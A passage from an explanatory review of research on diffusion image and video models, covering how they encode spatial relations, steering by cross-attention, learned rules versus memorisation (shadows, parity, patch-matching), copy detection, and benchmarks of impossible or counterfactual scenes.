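In the model with T5, the same search found no clear relation head. Wang and colleagues then hid one word at a time from the picture network. Hiding the relation word had little effect, but hiding the second shape word lowered the scores for shapes, colour pairings and relations by 50%, and hiding the first lowered relation accuracy by 15%. T5 had already mixed the relation into its codes for the shapes, so the picture network could get the relation from those codes.

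They treated the code for the second shape word as a sum of parts:

v ≈ average + v_shape2 + v_colour2 + v_shape1 + v_relation

They estimated the parts by fitting this sum to the codes from many prompts. The relation part accounted for 12% of the variation in T5's codes and 21% after the first layers that the picture network applies to the text. When they used this part in place of a relation word, head L3H7 produced the same kind of gradient across the picture as the relation head in the other model.

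The relation part can also be edited. In the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they changed the code for "square" to

v′ = v − v_lower left + 3 · v_lower right

The circle then appeared to the lower right of the square, with both shapes and colours unchanged. Wang and colleagues report that such edits consistently moved the objects, but they give example pictures and no success rate. The edit changes a word's code before it enters the picture network, so it is closer to a precise change of prompt than to an edit of the picture's activations. The result shows that the model follows this part of the code. However, nothing about the grey background makes one position less plausible than another, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if the new position broke a visual rule.

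### Equal accuracy from different mechanisms

On prompts worded like the training captions, the two models score almost equally well. Their scores diverge when the prompt has "the" before the second object, as in "red square is above the blue circle". The table also includes a model with CLIP's text encoder, and each cell gives the score without and with "the".

| Text encoder | Right colours on right shapes | Relation, loose score | Relation, strict score |
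|---|---|---|---|
| Random word codes | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| T5 | 0.82 → 0.89 | 0.81 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.31 |
| CLIP | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.70 → 0.68 |

With T5, the model still draws the right objects, even slightly more often, but it puts them in the wrong places. The test prompts cover all eight relations, so the average horizontal offset between the two objects should be about zero. It was less than one pixel without "the", but with "the" the first object was on average 34 pixels too far to the left, more than a quarter of the picture's width.

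This happens because T5 changes its code for "circle" when "the" comes before it, and part of that change points in the same direction as a spatial relation. In an invented example, the relation part is 1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and adding "the" shifts it by −1.5. "Right" becomes −0.5, which the picture network treats as left, while "left" becomes −2.5 and still works. In the real model, the cosine between the gradient from head L3H7 and the intended direction went from −0.98 before the change to 0.45 after it. A cosine of −0.98 is as useful as 0.98 if the sign is constant.

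With random word codes, "the" can't alter the vector for "circle" in this way. It only moves the later words along by one place. The model still follows the coarse rule well, but its exact placement gets a little worse. When "the" comes before both objects, the model's strict score falls from 0.76 to 0.61, while its loose score stays at 0.83.

The two mechanisms can reach the same accuracy because, in the training captions, the relation word always agrees with the relation part of the shape word's code. A model can use either and get the right picture, and the same is true for ordinary test prompts. Only a change that affects one source more than the other, such as unusual wording or an edit inside the network, can show which one the model uses.

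Wang and colleagues attribute the T5 model's fragility to its reliance on a single word's code for both the object and the relation. The CLIP results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The CLIP model also gets the relation mainly from the second shape word, and removing two of its heads makes the relations close to random, yet adding "the" does not harm it. Fragility seems to depend on how far the encoder's code moves along the relation directions when the wording changes, and T5's code moves a long way.

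The training captions also never had "the" directly before an object, although they included phrases such as "to the left of". Large models are trained on many captions with "the" before objects, so they are unlikely to fail in this particular way, but they might have similar weaknesses with rarer wordings.

### The limited evidence from a larger model

Wang and colleagues tried the same methods on PixArt-Sigma, a publicly available model trained on ordinary pictures. Only eight of 30 object pairs gave more than trivial accuracy for both the objects and their relation, partly because some objects tend to appear on one side regardless of the prompt.

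They hid words one at a time in one successful prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found that the spatial information was mostly in the relation word, with some in the nouns. This differs from the small T5 model, in which the relation word hardly mattered, even though PixArt-Sigma also uses a T5 encoder. One prompt is not enough to explain the difference.

To look for relation heads, they used a method that doesn't require any pictures. It computes each head's map Φ from the weights and compares it with a simple ramp that rises in the direction of the relation:

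score = (Φ · ramp) / |ramp|

with both maps centred on zero first. Three heads in PixArt-Sigma stood out. A high score shows only that a head *could* turn a relation into a gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that removing the heads is necessary to confirm their role, and they report such tests only for the small models. It remains unclear whether a large model places a dog beside a person with the same kind of circuit.

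### Moving objects by steering attention

Researchers were already using cross-attention to move objects in large models before anyone had traced such a circuit. In 2023, Epstein, Jabri and colleagues, in *Diffusion Self-Guidance for Controllable Image Generation*, did this in Google's Imagen. The patches that attend most to a word usually lie where its object will appear, so the centre of that attention is a good estimate of the object's position:

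centre = ( Σ x · A(x, y) / Σ A(x, y), Σ y · A(x, y) / Σ A(x, y) )

Here A(x, y) is how strongly the patch at (x, y) attends to the word. If the attention to "burger" is 3 at x = 0.2 and 1 at x = 0.6, the centre is at (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.3. To move the burger to 0.5, the method measures the distance from the centre to that target and uses the gradient of that distance to adjust the noise estimate, much as Readout Guidance does with depth. The total attention gives the object's size, and a thresholded attention map gives its shape. The method needs no extra network or training.

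Epstein and colleagues moved a huge sun around the sky near Tokyo Tower and a raccoon in a barrel around a waterfall, and they enlarged and shrank both. They publish sets of eight unselected results for several edits, but no success rates.

These edits provide little evidence about visual rules, because the method is designed to keep everything else the same. Its objective penalises changes to the other objects' shapes and to every object's appearance. If the light on the tower stayed the same after the sun moved, the model might lack a rule about light, or the method might have prevented the change. A test of the rule would move the sun without these penalties and check whether the light on the tower changed.

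The method also had trouble with objects that interact. In a scene with a potato sitting on a couch, holding a bowl of popcorn and watching football, Epstein and colleagues couldn't move the potato independently because the objects' attention maps overlapped. Strong guidance towards an object's appearance could also copy its position. Epstein and colleagues suspect that the network's appearance features contain layout information, which fits the position code that Loos and Linhardt later found in Stable Diffusion.

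Rastegar, Chatalbasheva and colleagues (2025), in *InfSplign*, used the same estimate of an object's centre to enforce relations instead of exact positions. For "a potted plant to the right of a clock", the method computes Δ, the distance by which the plant's centre lies to the right of the clock's, and penalises the model with

loss = f(α(m − Δ))

where m is the required gap, α sets how sharply the penalty rises, and f is a smooth function that is near zero once the gap is clearly large enough. Two more terms keep each object's attention concentrated and stop one object from dominating the other.

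They tested it on VISOR, a benchmark of 25,280 prompts with four pictures for each. The prompts cover every pairing of 80 everyday object types in four relations. Many of these objects rarely appear together in photographs.

| Model | Both objects appear | Relation correct when both appear | Relation correct in all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 30% | 63% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with InfSplign | 67% | 99% | 67% |
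| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 48% | 63% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with InfSplign | 77% | 99% | 76% |

Without steering, the models choose the right side only a little more often than chance, which is about half the time. With steering, they almost always place the objects correctly if both appear. In nearly all the remaining failures, at least one object is missing, a problem Rastegar and colleagues also name as the method's main limit for uncommon pairs.

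An object may be missing because the two objects often compete for the same patches and one of them loses. This seems more likely than the model suppressing a scene it treats as implausible. In a test of the separate loss terms in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the penalty for wrong placement alone raised the share of pictures with both objects from 33% to 59%. If the model had a rule against such pairs, there is no obvious reason why pushing the objects apart would overcome it.

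The published scores do not separate plausible arrangements from implausible ones, but VISOR would make this possible because it includes every object pair in all four relations. For example, a person is often seen above a surfboard but rarely below one. Both prompts contain the same objects, so if steering failed much more often for the person below the surfboard, the arrangement would have to be the cause.

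## Learned rule or memorised example: tests where the rule is known exactly

Some researchers draw their own training pictures according to a rule they have chosen. They then know every valid picture and every training picture, so they can count separately how many generated pictures obey the rule and how many are new. With photographs of streets, nobody can list every plausible picture, or check a generated one against billions of training pictures with complete confidence.

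A test has to count pictures that obey the rule separately from copies of training pictures, because every training picture obeys the rule and so any exact copy does too. Suppose a model makes 1,000 pictures, of which 900 obey the rule and 850 are copies. It looks 90% accurate, but only 50 of its 150 new pictures obey the rule.

In these experiments, researchers train small models from scratch and mostly measure the finished pictures instead of editing activations. The results show which kinds of rules a diffusion model can learn from pictures, which is useful to know before looking for a rule inside a model.

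### A sun, a pole and a shadow

Han and colleagues began by prompting large models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev drew a desert palace with shadows in the wrong direction, and a toy lion that faced the camera both in front of the mirror and in its reflection. For some other models, they made five pictures per prompt and picked out the unreasonable ones by hand, so the examples show that such errors happen, but not how often.

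To measure the problem, they drew four sets of simple pictures, each with a coarse rule and a fine rule, and trained a separate model on each set. Each model was a U-Net with self-attention and 14 million parameters that worked directly on the pixels of 32 × 32 pictures. The training set had 4,000 pictures for the shadow task and 2,000 for each of the others.

The fine rule for shadows is l₁h₂ = l₂h₁. Suppose the sun is 10 pixels to the left of the pole (l₁) and 5 pixels above its top (h₁), and the pole is 8 pixels high (h₂). The shadow must then lie to the right of the pole and be 10 × 8 / 5 = 16 pixels long (l₂). A 10-pixel shadow on the right would satisfy the coarse rule but break the fine one, because l₂h₁ would be 50 and l₁h₂ is 80.

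Han and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures for each task. A program found the parts of each picture by their colours, discarded pictures with missing parts, and measured the rest.

| Task | Coarse rule | Fine rule | Discarded | Coarse violations | Fit to the fine rule (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | l₁h₂ = l₂h₁ | 30% | 1 | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles at different distances | The nearer one is taller | Height × distance is the same for both | 40% | 0 | 0.83 |
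| Two touching circles | Different sizes | One radius is √2 times the other | 42% | 0 | 0.57 |
| Two squares | The upper one is smaller | The lower side is 1.5 times the upper | 25% | 0 | 0.79 |

(The paper's text prints another formula for the rectangles, but the one in its overview figure, used here, is the one that matches perspective.)

The models almost never broke a coarse rule, although the program could read only about 1,400 of the 2,000 shadow pictures. They followed the fine rules much less well. For the shadows, R² measures how closely l₁h₂ and l₂h₁ follow a straight line across the generated pictures. The program measured an R² near 1 for the training pictures, so measurement error doesn't explain the lower scores for the generated ones.

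Only ten shadow pictures met the fine rule to within 1%. That threshold is very strict for such small pictures, since the length of an 8-pixel shadow would have to be right to within 0.08 pixels.

More training raised R² from 0.19 after 200 passes through the data to 0.85 after 400, but R² then stayed about the same up to 4,000 passes. Ten times as much data, larger pictures and networks with up to 130 million parameters made little difference. Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise pictures that obey the fine rule and used it to steer generation, which raised R² for the shadows from 0.85 to 0.90. Similar classifiers were right only 60% to 80% of the time on finished pictures, so the difference between a correct shadow and a slightly wrong one is evidently hard to detect, even for a trained network.

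### What the shadow scores mean

The shadow pictures don't test the whole formula. The program that drew them always put the sun at twice the height of the pole, so h₁ and h₂ were equal and the rule reduces to l₂ = l₁. Every training shadow was as long as the sun's distance from the pole. A model could fit these pictures perfectly by matching two lengths, without using height.

The example with the 16-pixel shadow obeys the full rule but lies outside the training data. A model that had learned the shortcut would draw a 10-pixel shadow instead. An internal edit could show which of the two a model had learned, though no one appears to have tried this. An experimenter would lower the sun during generation, as others have edited depth, and then measure the shadow. A correctly lengthened shadow would be strong evidence for the geometric rule, because the training data contains no such shadows.

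The sun's distance from the pole was either 0 to 6 pixels or 10 to 16 pixels. A model could therefore score close to the R² of 0.85 by learning only that near suns go with short shadows and far suns with long ones, then picking a random length within the right range. A rough calculation from these ranges gives such a model an R² of about 0.81, if it draws the heights correctly and near and far suns are equally common. Completely random lengths would give about 0.01. So the trained model clearly links the shadow's length to the sun's position, but it may do little more than tell near from far. Separate scores for each range would settle this, but the published scores combine the two.

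The near-perfect coarse score is even harder to interpret, because a model would also get it by staying close to its training pictures, which never show the sun and shadow on the same side.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the ten most accurate pictures were copies. They described each picture by 13 numbers, four for the geometry and nine for the colours, and measured its distance to the nearest training pictures. The distances were around 0.3 or more, which they take as evidence that the pictures were new. But when they compared the geometry alone, the nearest training picture was only 0.01 to 0.04 away (between a third of a pixel and just over one pixel), so most of the novelty was in the colours.

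That doesn't prove copying either. The geometry varies only in the height of the pole, the distance of the sun and which side the sun is on. With 4,000 training pictures, almost any correct layout will closely resemble one of them.

### A proof about patches that cannot share information

Han and colleagues also prove that a simple denoising network can't learn an exact rule. In their mathematical setting, a picture consists of patches. The first contains a pattern u at strength ζ and the second contains a pattern v at strength 1 − ζ, so the two strengths always add up to 1.

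An ideal denoiser estimates both strengths from the noisy picture, and its estimates also add up to 1. The two-layer network in the proof has a separate set of neurons for each patch, so it estimates each patch's strength from that patch alone. Because the noise in the two patches is independent, the errors in the two estimates are independent too.

For example, noise might make strengths of 0.3 and 0.7 look like 0.4 and 0.65. Separate estimates would then add up to 1.05 instead of 1. The second patch implies that ζ is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, so a network with access to both patches could average this with the 0.4 from the first patch and estimate the strengths as 0.375 and 0.625.

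The theorem puts a lower limit on the error that remains after training converges. This limit is above zero as long as the patches have many more dimensions than the network has neurons per patch. In the simplest case, with one linear neuron per patch, the network learns both patterns but never gets the sum exactly right. Han and colleagues compare this to the success with coarse rules and failure with fine ones.

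They conclude that the usual training objective is incompatible with learning precise rules. The proof supports a narrower conclusion, because the ideal denoiser minimises the same objective and still follows the rule. The failure arises because the network in the proof can't pass information between patches. Attention layers can, as in the circuit that places one shape above another. The U-Nets in the shadow task also had attention layers, so the theorem doesn't explain their errors.

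### Parity and the two clocks

Parity is a more revealing rule because a model can't obey it just by staying close to its training data. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained diffusion transformers on black-and-white pictures of 6 × 6 pixels. They divided the 36 pixels into groups of G and required an even number of black pixels in every group.

With G = 3, a valid group has either no black pixels or two, which allows four of the eight possible patterns. Changing any single pixel in a valid picture breaks the rule, so a picture that is almost identical to a training picture can still be wrong. If a model chose pixels at random, all 12 groups would be valid in one picture out of 2¹² = 4,096 on average.

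At intervals during training, the researchers generated 2,048 pictures from the same set of starting noises and recorded two times, which they call clocks:

- the rule onset, the first step at which more than 90% of the pictures obey the rule in every group
- the copying onset, the first step at which more than 10% exactly match a training picture

Between the two lies what they call the innovation window, when most of the pictures are valid and new.

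The rule onset depended mainly on G. It came after about 10³ steps for groups of two, 10⁴ for groups of three and 10⁵ for groups of four, so each extra pixel made learning roughly ten times slower. The copying onset hardly depended on the rule. It grew slightly faster than the number of training pictures, N:

copying onset ≈ 35 · N^1.14 steps

With N = 4,096, 35 × N^1.14 is about 460,000 steps. Each step uses 256 pictures, so by then training has used each picture about 29,000 times. Doubling the training set multiplies the number of steps before copying by 2^1.14, or about 2.2.

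| Pixels per group | Rule onset | Steps left before copying starts (N = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 | about 459,000 |
| 3 | about 10,000 | about 450,000 |
| 4 | about 100,000 | about 360,000 |
| 6 | unreliable | little or none |
| 9 or more | not within 1,000,000 steps | none |

With groups of six, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 pictures started copying them before learning the rule, but models trained on 4,096 or more could learn it. The tenfold pattern would predict that this rule takes ten million steps to learn. Since these models could learn it in runs of only one million, the pattern can't hold exactly beyond the three group sizes it comes from.

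No model learned the rule when groups had nine or more pixels, including one with 12 layers and about 130 million parameters. Wang and colleagues attribute the accuracy these models reached entirely to memorisation. Larger models learned the easier rules sooner but also started copying sooner, so a larger model doesn't necessarily have a longer innovation window.

A rule that covers many pixels is not always hard to learn. In another task, every picture had to contain exactly K white pixels out of 36, and the models learned this about as fast as parity with groups of two. The count depends on a sum, so a network can correct it by adding up the pixels and making them all a little lighter or darker. Parity depends on a product of G values, so to correct one pixel the network needs the values of all the others in its group.

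Shadow geometry also involves products, but it is smooth, so a slightly higher sun gives a slightly shorter shadow. Changing one pixel, by contrast, reverses the parity of a group. The failure at nine pixels is therefore weak evidence about whether diffusion models can learn optics.

### Evidence of a rule during training

To see what changes at each onset, Wang and colleagues measured how well the network removed noise from three sets of pictures: its training pictures, held-back valid pictures, and random black-and-white pictures. At first the errors were the same for all three. Around the rule onset, the error on the random pictures separated from the other two, which stayed equal until about the time copying began.

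During the innovation window, the network handled valid pictures it had never trained on just as well as pictures it had trained on thousands of times. But the random pictures break the rule in about half of their groups, so they don't test how the network handles pictures that almost follow the rule.

To study near misses, Wang and colleagues compared four pictures that were identical except at two pixels. One was a training picture, one was a valid picture outside the training set, and the other two were invalid pictures halfway between them. Before the rule onset, the regions from which denoising led to each picture were about the same size. After it, the regions around the two valid pictures grew by about the same amount, while those around the invalid pictures shrank. This is better evidence of a rule than the coarse score in the shadow task. A model that only stayed close to its data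 would not be expected to favour the new valid picture, which is two pixels from the training picture, over the invalid ones, which are one pixel away. Once copying began, the region around the training picture expanded into the region around the new valid picture.

Copying develops gradually, so the 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Even the new, valid pictures were moving closer to the training set well before the onset of copying. A model can therefore pass a test for exact copies while its training pictures already increasingly influence what it makes.

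### Counting the memorised pieces

Wang and colleagues also looked for copying within pictures, and found that most of the valid groups of up to 12 pixels in the generated pictures had appeared in the training set. They conclude that new pictures arise mainly by recombining memorised groups, a process they call combinatorial creativity.

Counting the possible groups weakens this conclusion. A group of G pixels has 2^(G−1) valid patterns, and N training pictures contain N × 36/G groups. For N = 4,096, these counts are as follows.

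| Pixels per group | Valid patterns | Groups in the training set | Average appearances per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 49,152 | 12,288 |
| 4 | 8 | 36,864 | 4,608 |
| 6 | 32 | 24,576 | 768 |
| 9 | 256 | 16,384 | 64 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 12,288 | 6 |
| 18 | 131,072 | 8,192 | 0.06 |

With up to nine pixels per group, practically every valid pattern was in the training data, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would produce only "memorised" groups. With groups of 12, only about five of the 2,048 patterns would be missing from the training set. With groups of 18, about 94% would be missing, which would make a good test, but no model learned that rule. Wang and colleagues calculate the share of repeats a fair sampler would produce, and it is practically 100% for the rules the models learned.

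*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* gives a formula that makes the problem explicit. Suppose a model generates N_g valid pieces, N_c of them appear in the training set, and the training set contains a fraction f of all valid pieces. The estimated share of copying is

λ = (N_c − N_g · f) / (N_g · (1 − f))

If the training set contains half of all valid pieces, about 500 of every 1,000 pieces from a fair sampler would match it. A model with 700 matches has λ = (700 − 500) / 500 = 0.4, as if it copied 40% of its pieces and sampled the rest fairly. When the training set contains every valid piece (f = 1), as in the parity experiments with small groups, the numerator and denominator are both zero and λ is undefined.

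Whole pictures show more clearly whether a model has memorised its training examples. With groups of three, there are 4¹² valid pictures (almost 17 million), and the training set contains about 0.02% of them. If nearly all of a model's pictures contain only valid groups and few match a training picture, the model is clearly not just copying its training data. It could still be using a memorised list of the four allowed patterns for each group, but for a rule this small, storing the complete list is equivalent to learning the rule.

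A better experiment would leave some valid patterns out of the training data, for example eight of the 32 patterns for groups of six. If the model produced the missing patterns as often as the others, it could not have memorised them. If it never produced them, the result would be ambiguous, because the training data would also fit a narrower rule that forbids those eight patterns.

### How local patches produce new pictures and extra eyes

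Kamb and Ganguli explain how a model can recombine fragments without storing a list of them. Their theory assumes that the network can see only a small window around each pixel. The best such a network can do is compare the window with patches of the training pictures. At each step, the theory gives every training patch p a weight

W(p) ∝ exp(−distance² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ))

where the distance is between the current window and the patch, after scaling the patch by √ᾱₜ to match the noisy picture. The pixel then moves towards the weighted average of the patches' central pixels.

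Suppose two training patches have squared distances of 2 and 4 from the current window. When the noise variance 1 − ᾱₜ is close to 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the pixel moves towards a mixture of the two. When the variance falls to 0.1, the same distances give the closer patch more than 99.99% of the weight. Each pixel therefore gradually comes to depend on one training patch, and its final colour is that of the central pixel in the patch that best matches its surroundings.

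If the window covered the whole picture, every pixel would end up matching the same training picture, and the result would be a copy. With small windows, distant pixels can match different training pictures. Neighbouring windows overlap, which keeps the joins consistent, and the result is a new picture made of patches from the training pictures.

The same process causes errors. Late in generation, the window is too small to contain a whole body. Two regions several pixels apart can each become a leg even when the body already has enough, because neither region has information about the total. Networks with attention make fewer such errors but still make some. In slides from July 2025, Kamb and Ganguli show a three-eyed dog generated by a network with attention. The eyes line up with features in the picture that the local theory predicts from the same starting noise. The slides also show a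 similar defect in an image from a much larger model.

Patch-matching alone can satisfy any rule that fits inside the window, such as the shape of a door frame or the join between a wall and the ground. It can't keep distant parts of an image consistent once the windows have become small. This may be why models follow coarse rules better than fine ones. A model settles the overall layout, including the side on which a shadow falls, while its windows are wide. It determines exactly where the shadow ends later, when the sun may be outside the window. Nobody has tested this explanation on the shadow task, and the attention layers in those models could supply information from outside the window.

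Patch-matching can also imitate a rule about location. For a U-Net trained on photographs of faces, the theory was most accurate when it required each patch to come from the same place in a training picture. Such a model puts eyes where eyes usually are. It could also draw doors near the bottom of the picture because photographs usually show them there, without using a rule that connects doors to walls. Moving the house upwards with an internal edit would test this, since a model with such a rule should move the door as well.

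### Detecting copies in large models

In the parity task, a copy is an exact match. But large models rarely reproduce every pixel of a training image, so researchers need a similarity score and a threshold to identify copies. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared several scores on 1,500 pictures they made with Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 300 prompts known to trigger memorisation. They labelled each picture by hand as a full copy, a partial copy or not a copy.

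One score, SSCD, uses a network built to detect copies to turn each picture into a vector, then takes the cosine between two pictures' vectors. Another, MS-SSIM, directly compares the pictures' brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. With thresholds from earlier work, both scores separated full copies from non-copies with more than 99% accuracy.

Partial copies were much harder to detect. Both scores separated them from non-copies with only about 65% accuracy, even though a randomly chosen partial copy had a higher SSCD score than a randomly chosen non-copy about 99% of the time. Since SSCD ranked the pictures well, most of its errors must come from the choice of threshold. A published memorisation rate can therefore depend heavily on which threshold the researchers chose.

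Di and colleagues look for partial copies by separating each picture into foreground and background. They compare the whole generated picture with a training picture, then the two foregrounds, and then the two backgrounds. If a model takes a lamp from a training photograph and puts it on a beach, the whole pictures may look different, but the foregrounds will match. Similarly, a door in an editing experiment might come from a single photograph but look new because the house around it is new.

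The search for matches covered only 498 training pictures that earlier work had identified as memorised, so "not memorised" means that the generated picture matched none of those. Comparing one generated picture with about 500 training pictures took 24 seconds with MS-SSIM and more than five minutes with SSCD. Even with MS-SSIM, comparing it with a billion pictures would take about a year and a half, so researchers usually narrow the search to likely candidates first. Di and colleagues used an old model mainly because nobody had compiled a set of memorised pictures for the newer ones.

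Another test is to change the seed and see whether the picture changes. In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) describe memorisation as producing near-identical copies from the paired prompt, even with different seeds. If a prompt always gives the same house, the model has probably memorised it. But varied pictures can still be copies. Di and colleagues found that 20 pictures from one prompt could match as many as 17 different training pictures. Many of their examples came from groups of similar prompts, such as advertisements for carpets.

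Other methods look at the model's predictions during generation and need no training pictures. Kim and colleagues analyse the two predictions that classifier-free guidance combines, one with the prompt and one without it, when the model has memorised a picture x\*. At the first step, the latent is pure noise, so the prediction without the prompt is close to the average of the training data, μ. The prediction with the prompt can already be close to x\*. Guidance of strength g then combines them into

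μ + g(x\* − μ)

If one value in the latent is 0.5 on average and 0.6 in the memorised picture, a guidance strength of 7.5 gives 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25. Guidance thus exaggerates the differences between the memorised picture and the average. The next step starts from the altered latent, so the prompt begins to influence even the prediction that doesn't use it.

An unusually large gap between the two predictions at the start can therefore be a sign of memorisation. A small gap later on is weaker evidence, because although both predictions must be close to the training picture for the final picture to be a copy, they can also agree on a picture that is not in the training data. The analysis assumes ideal predictions, which real networks only approximate. An internal edit in just one of the two runs would also change the gap, so an experimenter should use this test before making the edit.

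Ordinary pictures need the most careful checking. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* found, in a test on 10,000 photographs of faces, that a model copied faces with common combinations of attributes earlier in training than faces with unusual combinations. If the same holds for buildings, a brick house with its door in the usual place would be among the first pictures a model memorises. The formula for λ could correct for this in principle, but it requires labels for all the relevant attributes and a count of the valid combinations, which nobody has for photographs of streets.

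## Asking for impossible scenes in words

A picture that breaks a visual rule is less likely to be copied from the training data, which contains few pictures like it. The simplest way to get one is to prompt the model for a scene that contradicts what photographs usually show. The experimenter then checks whether the model draws the scene as described, draws the usual version, or produces something incoherent. This method doesn't require access to activations, so it works on the newest commercial models, including some whose makers don't disclose how they generate pictures.

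### The full wine glass and the clock

Photographs rarely show a wine glass filled to the brim. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, users reported that DALL-E left space at the top of the glass however they worded the request. A user later wrote in the thread that OpenAI's next image model seems to have solved the problem. The evidence is anecdotal, and the request is ambiguous. In *Follow Up*, a user asked Google's Nano Banana 2 for a full glass of wine and got what most restaurants would call full, with space below the rim, which is arguably a correct reading of the words.

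Clocks make a better test because their hands have exact positions. Advertisers have set watches to 10:10 for decades, and image models tend to draw that time too. A clock at 2:35 is possible, but a model has to depart from a strong default to draw it. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) asked models for a range of times and found 10:10 on 26% of the clocks from Flux.1, 34% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 48% from the newer Flux.2.

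The most thorough test is in *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026). Cazzaniga asked 20 current models for a picture of three identical clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, using four versions of the prompt. AI readers recorded where the hands pointed.

| What the prompt gave | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| The times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| The position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
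| The same words plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Results varied widely around the averages. Two versions of GPT 2.5 drew every requested time from text alone. Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 unless they were given the drawing. Flux.3 never got all three clocks right from text.

A clock also contains a fine rule, because the hour hand moves as the minutes pass:

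hour hand's angle = 30° × hour + 0.5° × minutes

At 2:35 the hour hand should be at 77.5°, a little past halfway from the 2 to the 3. The main score allows an error of 0.6 hours, or 18°, so a hand pointing at the 3 (90°) counts as correct. With a limit of 0.3 hours, that hand counts as wrong, and the share of fully correct pictures drops from 34% to 19% for times written in digits. Some of the drop comes from a stricter limit on the minute hand, but the models probably achieve some of their success by placing each hand roughly right without getting the exact relation between them.

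### Benchmarks of altered worlds

Developers can fix a single failure once it becomes famous, so researchers have built large sets of unusual prompts. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,276 prompts in 1,092 groups of three, based on school-level physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. In an invented example of such a group, the first prompt is factual and describes an apple falling from someone's hand. The second describes gravity pointing upwards and the apple rising to the ceiling. The third describes only gravity pointing upwards and someone letting go of an apple, so the model has to infer that the apple rises.

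The scores below, from 0 to 1, are those given by one of the study's two automatic judges.

| Model | Ordinary rule | Altered rule, result stated | Altered rule, result implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BAGEL with written reasoning | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

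FLUX.2-dev's score of 0.48 combines questions about the altered rule (weighted 12 to 16), the surroundings (7 to 9) and picture quality (1 to 3), so it doesn't mean that the model followed the rule 48% of the time. With weights of 14, 8 and 2, an otherwise good picture that fails to follow the altered rule would still score (8 + 2) / 24 = 0.42. The scores for altered rules also drop to zero whenever the model's picture for the matching factual prompt scores below 0.5. Comparing the columns is more informative. All 14 models did worse when the prompt left out the result, which suggests that working out an unfamiliar consequence is a separate difficulty from drawing it.

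*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses stricter scoring. Its 801 prompts include a group that contradicts common knowledge, such as a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. To count under the strict score, a picture must first pass some easy questions, such as whether the main objects are there, and then meet every hard requirement.

On the counterfactual prompts, Nano Banana Pro had the highest strict score of any image model, 27.8 out of 100. Four successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-Image scored 7.0, 10.1, 14.0 and 23.0. FLUX.1 dev and FLUX.2 dev scored 2.9 and 3.6. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, the version that scored 23.0, seems to be one of the two models that drew every clock correctly, so success on a well-known case is weak evidence of skill with unusual scenes in general.

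### Impossible videos

Video can show impossible events that a single frame cannot, such as a glass that never fills as water pours into it. Bai, Ci and Shou (2025), in *Impossible Videos*, gave 260 such prompts to ten models and had people label the results. The best model, Mochi 1, produced a good-quality video of the requested event for 37.3% of the prompts. OpenAI's Sora produced good-quality videos for 98.4% of the prompts but showed the requested event for only 26.0%. Failed videos either had obvious visual defects or showed the right objects in a normal scene. The defects resemble the collapse that follows some edits to a model's internals.

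*BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 100 prompts, such as one for a barking cat and one for shattered glass that reassembles itself. Two people answered a total of 1,364 yes-or-no questions about the subject, action, setting, sound and timing of the sound.

| Model | Overall | Subject | Action | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
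| Sora 2 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

Runway leads because it produces no sound, so it had no score for the two sound categories, in which the other models did poorly. The three visual scores average 0.85 for Sora 2, 0.83 for Runway and 0.82 for Veo 3.1.

The action score matters most because the impossible part of a prompt is usually an action. A video of an ordinary cat on a porch would get full marks for subject and setting. These scores can't be compared with Mochi 1's 37.3%, which counts only videos that succeeded as a whole.

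A model that often breaks physical laws by accident can gain credit when a prompt asks for a violation, because it will sometimes break the right law. In *T2VPhysBench* (2025), Wan 2.1 scored highest of ten models on ordinary prompts, but its score fell from 0.42 to 0.31 when the prompts asked for violations of physical laws. SD Video, which scored lowest on ordinary prompts, rose from 0.19 to 0.31.

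### Comparing denoising errors

Another test uses the model's noise estimates instead of prompting for impossible scenes or judging generated videos. If a model has learned which events are likely, these estimates should be more accurate for a ball that bounces normally than for one that bounces higher than the point it fell from.

Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, made pairs of computer-animated clips that look alike, except that one obeys physics and the other doesn't. They added the same noise ε to both clips, ran the model at ten noise levels, and averaged the squared error of its estimate ε̂:

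L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

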